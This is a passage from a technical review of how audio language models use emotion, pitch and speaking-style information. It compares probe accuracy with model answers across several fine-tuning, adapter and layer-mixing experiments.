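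The training clips came from CREMA-D. The prompt listed six emotions and included an instruction to rely on the audio. Billa then tested the model on 1,002 other clips, split equally among the emotions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the probes applied to the last layer.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, emotion | 17.3 | 61.8 |
| Probe, emotion | 55.7 | 63.2 |
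| Probe, speaker | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| Probe, words | 99.9 | 99.4 |

The probe-answer gap for emotion shrank from 38.4 points to 1.4. The original model answered "neutral" for most clips, so it scored close to the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. Since the probe improved by only 7.5 points, most of the gain in the model's answers came from better use of information that was already readable.

The new scores are also close to the 62.1 per cent that a probe reached at the adapter's output, which this training did not change. Further gains may therefore require a better encoder or adapter, though a decoder can extract more information than a linear probe on averaged vectors.

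The speaker probe was about twelve times better than guessing, since chance with 91 speakers is 1.1 per cent, though Billa describes it as at chance. Its accuracy stayed stable, which shows that emotion training did not make speakers easier or harder to read. Billa concludes that the training objective determines which information a decoder can use. The published comparison has no model that received the same amount of training on another task, so it doesn't separate learning about emotion from learning the answer format. Familiar voices may also have helped, as with the emotion probes.

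Two other experiments suggest that much of the benefit comes from the decoder. *Finding Emotions Where They Belong* (2026) applied low-rank training to the language model alone, then to the audio encoder as well, and finally trained the adapter too. Accuracy on IEMOCAP was 63.4 per cent with the language model alone, 63.2 per cent with the encoder added, and 65.8 per cent with all three. Adding both the encoder and the adapter helped more on a task that required marking when each emotion occurred, raising the score from 54.1 to 61.1.

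*Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs* (2026) examined what low-rank training changes in Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. Both models improved on three of four benchmarks, and in all six cases their answers became more sensitive to removing or replacing the recording. Information flow from the audio to the answer options mattered most in the early to middle layers, both before and after training. After training, the flow from the options to the answer became prominent in the middle to late layers. Training seems to have mainly improved the models' ability to choose an answer using information from the audio.

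### Retraining only the answer letters

Jo and colleagues changed much less of the model. For multiple-choice questions, they retrained only the rows of the output matrix that score the answer letters, which contain about 10,000 to 26,000 weights per task. Average accuracy over six tasks rose by 30 to 42 percentage points, depending on the encoder.

If each class keeps the same letter, this is equivalent to training a linear probe on the last position's final state and using its prediction as the answer. The gain shows that the information reached the position where the model answers, which a probe on the audio positions can't establish. It isn't evidence of a general skill, since rows fitted to musical instruments would probably not help with emotions.

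Jo and colleagues report smaller and less consistent gains from low-rank training of the decoder's layers than from training the letter rows. They trained the letter rows for each task, so the comparison favours those rows if the low-rank training used their general mixture of transcription, sound captioning and emotion data.

The researchers also replaced Whisper with encoders trained to reconstruct the waveform, which should help if Whisper discards too much of the sound. Emotion recognition got worse, with a macro-F1 of .356 to .400, compared with .462 for the small version of Whisper. Linear probes also did worse on these encoders, averaging 46 to 62 per cent across 15 tasks, against 83 per cent for Whisper. The replacements may therefore have kept more detail, but in a form that was harder to read.

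Retraining the output matrix can help only if the information lasts to the end of the decoder. In VocalGrad, listeners correctly identified the direction of a change in sound 94.4 per cent of the time, while the best of five models averaged 51.8 per cent, where chance is 50. Probes could still read volume and background noise in late layers, and Ryu and Yanaka attribute the failures on these to the output matrix. Information about pitch and speaking speed had faded by then, so correcting those failures probably requires changes earlier in the model.

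Making a model give a particular answer more often is easier than making it more accurate. Without any training, Peng and Nuchged shifted a model's answers towards a class, such as questions, by adding the average direction for that class to the state at the answer position. The edit did not selectively correct mistakes. Such an edit can make a model recognise more questions but also label more statements as questions. Tests with balanced classes, like Billa's, are therefore more informative than the number of errors corrected in one class.

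### Choosing encoder layers according to the question

Pang and colleagues had found that pitch, volume and vocal range were easier to read from early or middle encoder layers than from the last one. Their Prompt-Conditioned Layer Mixer gives the decoder access to those layers. For a written question $p$, it computes

$$a = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{BERT}(p))\right), \qquad \tilde Z = \sum_{l} a_l\, P_l\left(H_l\right)$$

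BERT, a small text encoder, turns the question into a vector, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) turns that vector into one weight $a_l$ per encoder layer. $H_l$ contains the states of layer $l$, and $P_l$ is that layer's own adapter. The decoder receives the weighted sum $\tilde Z$ in place of the last layer's adapted vectors. The MLP could give more weight to layer 5 for a question about pitch, and to the last layer for a question about meaning. The weights depend only on the question, so a given question produces the same weights for every recording.

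The mixer uses layers 5, 15, 25 and 30 along with the last layer. Pang and colleagues kept the encoder frozen throughout. They first trained the mixer and the new adapters with the language model frozen, then fine-tuned the language model.

The last step was direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer a right answer $y^+$ to a wrong answer $y^-$:

$$\mathcal L = -\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

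Here $x$ is the recording with its question, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of that model from before this step, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the right answer, relative to the copy, more than it raises the probability of the wrong answer. $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss depends on this difference. This step updates only the language model.

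The table gives accuracy in per cent. The MMSU columns cover the voice questions in that benchmark.

| Training | Audio Flamingo 3, VoxParadox | Audio Flamingo 3, MMSU | Qwen2-Audio, VoxParadox | Qwen2-Audio, MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 37.7 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 34.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 49.4 |
| Fine-tuning and preferences | 40.3 | 45.6 | 44.5 | 47.9 |
| Fine-tuning and mixer | 60.0 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 65.2 |
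| Fine-tuning, mixer and preferences | 65.2 | 54.8 | 72.3 | 63.3 |

### The encoder's share and the decoder's share

Fine-tuning without the mixer doubled Audio Flamingo 3's score on VoxParadox, but about 10 points of that gain could come from the model guessing instead of following the false claims. The original model had scored 38.8 per cent on the reversed clips, more than it scored on the normal clips after fine-tuning.

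Adding encoder layers without training the language model also improved accuracy only slightly. In a pilot experiment, Pang and colleagues placed the adapted vectors from layers 5 and 15 after the usual ones and trained only the new adapters. Accuracy rose from 17.4 to 19.8 per cent, or to 20.8 when they multiplied the layer-5 vectors by ten.

Fine-tuning alone therefore added 17.4 points and extra layers alone added 2.4, but fine-tuning with the mixer added 42.6. The encoder's share of this gain depends on the order of the steps. If fine-tuning comes first, the mixer adds 25.2 points. If the extra layers come first, they add 2.4, and the remaining 40.3 come after the language model starts to learn. This is what one would expect if the model is limited both by which details reach the decoder and by whether the decoder has learned to use them.

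These figures are approximate because the pilot and the mixer combine the layers differently. Testing the mixer before fine-tuning the language model would be a better comparison. The mixer runs also had an extra training stage and more adapters. A mixer that received five copies of the last layer would show how much of the gain comes from these additions.

The results for individual tasks make it more likely that the earlier layers themselves matter. On comparing pitch, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 23.0 per cent with fine-tuning alone and 83.0 per cent with the mixer, while Qwen2-Audio rose from 36.5 to 99.5 per cent. Both models also improved greatly on volume and vocal range. Speed is an exception, because fine-tuning alone already reached 81.0 per cent in Audio Flamingo 3 and 85.5 per cent in Qwen2-Audio, and Audio Flamingo 3 fell to 63.5 per cent with the mixer. The last layer evidently contains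 enough information about speed, which fits the finding that tempo is easiest to read from the late layers of many speech encoders.

The scores on these comparisons are high partly because the models trained on the same kinds of task. The training data included 20,000 examples of each, which Pang and colleagues made from celebrity speech with the same signal processing as VoxParadox. The MMSU results are better evidence of a general improvement. On MMSU's voice questions, the mixer added 9.3 points for Audio Flamingo 3 and 15.8 for Qwen2-Audio, compared with fine-tuning alone.

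Preference training had a smaller and less consistent effect. Without the mixer, it lowered Qwen2-Audio's scores on both benchmarks, and with the mixer, it lowered the MMSU score. Pang and colleagues present preference training as a way to teach models to reject the answer the words imply, but they chose the wrong answers at random from the other options, and the training recordings had no planted false claims. Fine-tuning and the mixer had already reduced the share of Audio Flamingo 3's answers that followed the false claim from 68.5 to 26.3 per cent, and preference training reduced it only to 22.6 per cent.

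### An adapter trained to suppress the words

Koduru and colleagues tried to make Qwen2-Audio more sensitive to speaking style by training only its linear adapter, which has about 5 million parameters. They attached two classifiers, one to predict speaking style and the other to predict content. Both classifiers trained normally, but a gradient reversal layer flipped the sign of the content classifier's gradient before it reached the adapter. The adapter therefore learned to make style easier to predict and content harder.

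The attempt failed. The leakage ratio, which is near 1 when the model's tone labels follow the words, rose from .977 to .979. The link between the answers and the content weakened slightly, from .234 to .203, but the link between the answers and the style also weakened, from .006 to .004.

Koduru and colleagues infer that style and content share dimensions in the encoder's output and that no linear map can separate them. Their own probes contradict this. Let $W$ be the weights of a linear probe for style on the encoder's output $h$, with seven rows of 1280 numbers, and let $W^{+}$ be its pseudoinverse. The linear map $Q = W^{+}W$ keeps only the directions that the probe reads, and

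$$W(Qh) = WW^{+}Wh = Wh$$

The map leaves the style scores unchanged, although it removes at least 1,273 of the 1,280 dimensions and most of the content with them. The remaining dimensions, at most seven, may still hold some content, but not enough to keep a probe from detecting the style, since the probe at the adapter identified an unfamiliar speaker's style 78.5 per cent of the time.

Shared dimensions do not prevent separation either. If one number is content plus style and another is content minus style, subtracting the second from the first leaves only style. Complete separation is impossible if the style directions lie entirely within those along which content varies, but the failed training doesn't show that they do.

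A simpler explanation is that neither classifier measured what the language model would output. Style was already readable at the adapter, so making it more readable was no reason to expect the frozen decoder to start mentioning it. The evaluation prompt also instructed the model to repeat the words, which the adapter was learning to suppress. The result therefore only weakly supports the claim that a nonlinear adapter or a retrained encoder is necessary.

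### Higher probe scores without different replies

Training can also make emotion much easier for a probe to read without detectably changing the model's replies. In *Subliminal Prosody Learning*, Koduru, Alharthi and colleagues trained low-rank corrections in a few layers of three models with an emotion classification objective. In the layers whose weights they had not changed, probe accuracy rose by an average of 32.0 percentage points in Qwen2.5-Omni, 22.0 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 13.6 in MOSS-Audio-4B.

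Training did not change the weights of the frozen layers. Each layer adds its result to the states it receives and passes them on, so a change in one layer alters the input to every later layer, including frozen ones. Layers before the first trained layer still produce the same output for the same input.

Only Qwen2.5-Omni's replies became significantly more sensitive to the tone of voice. The effect was larger for happy speech (1.03) than for sad speech (0.48), and close to zero for neutral speech (0.04). Koduru, Alharthi and colleagues suggest that readability may have to pass a threshold before it affects replies. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, and Qwen2.5-Omni already responded to speaking style more than most models. The result for Audio Flamingo 3 does support their conclusion that a model doesn't necessarily use information that is linearly readable.

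Billa's experiment had the opposite pattern, with a gain of 7.5 points for the probe and 44.5 for the answers. The difference probably comes from the objective, since Billa trained the model to write the emotion, while a classification objective can succeed without changing what the model writes. The tests also differ, since one requires the model to name an emotion on request and the other to take it into account in conversation.

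### A frozen language model that responds to tone

Kang, Jia and colleagues, in *Frozen Large Language Models Can Perceive Paralinguistic Aspects of Speech* (2025), left the language model, Llama 3 8B, unchanged and trained a speech encoder with a billion parameters and an adapter with 100 million. To make the training examples, they gave Llama the transcript of a recording with a written tag for the speaker's emotion and saved its reply. They then trained the encoder to produce, from the recording alone, vectors that would lead Llama to the same reply. For example, Llama should respond to a laughing speaker as it would to the same words tagged "laughing".

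Training used the usual next-token prediction loss on the reply. Unlike the loss in the gradient-reversal experiment, this loss depended directly on the language model's output.

The table shows the effect of adding training tasks, measured on 2,157 clips from two new speakers with 15 styles. The probe takes the average of the adapter's output vectors as input. A larger Llama model rated how well each reply took account of the speaker's emotion.

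| Encoder training | Probe (%) | Style named correctly (%) | Emotion rating (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies and transcription | 31.2 | 13.9 | 5.59 |
| Emotion-dependent replies and transcription | 68.2 | 41.3 | 7.56 |
| The same, plus captions | 73.2 | 60.0 | 7.45 |
| The same, plus naming the style | 78.4 | 81.5 | 7.54 |

The first version of the emotion training improved the replies. The added tasks did not improve them further, but nearly doubled how often the model named the style correctly. A model can therefore respond suitably to a tone it often can't name, so a large probe-answer gap on a naming task does not show that the model ignores the voice.

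Before the emotion training, the probe could read little style from the vectors that Llama received, so the limit was largely in those vectors. The encoder already had the information, since a separate classifier reached 80.8 per cent using its intermediate layers from before this training. That classifier was a transformer, so its score isn't directly comparable with the linear probe's, but the result suggests that training mainly moved existing information into the encoder's output. The layer mixer solves a similar problem by reading the intermediate layers directly.

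Billa argues that no adapter can make a text-trained decoder sensitive to directions it did not encounter in training. Kang and colleagues' result is compatible with that claim, because their encoder may have learned to represent tone along directions that Llama already used for written descriptions of emotion. Billa also argues that the solution is to change the training objective, not the encoder. The two are hard to separate in Kang and colleagues' work, because they changed the objective and trained only the encoder and adapter.
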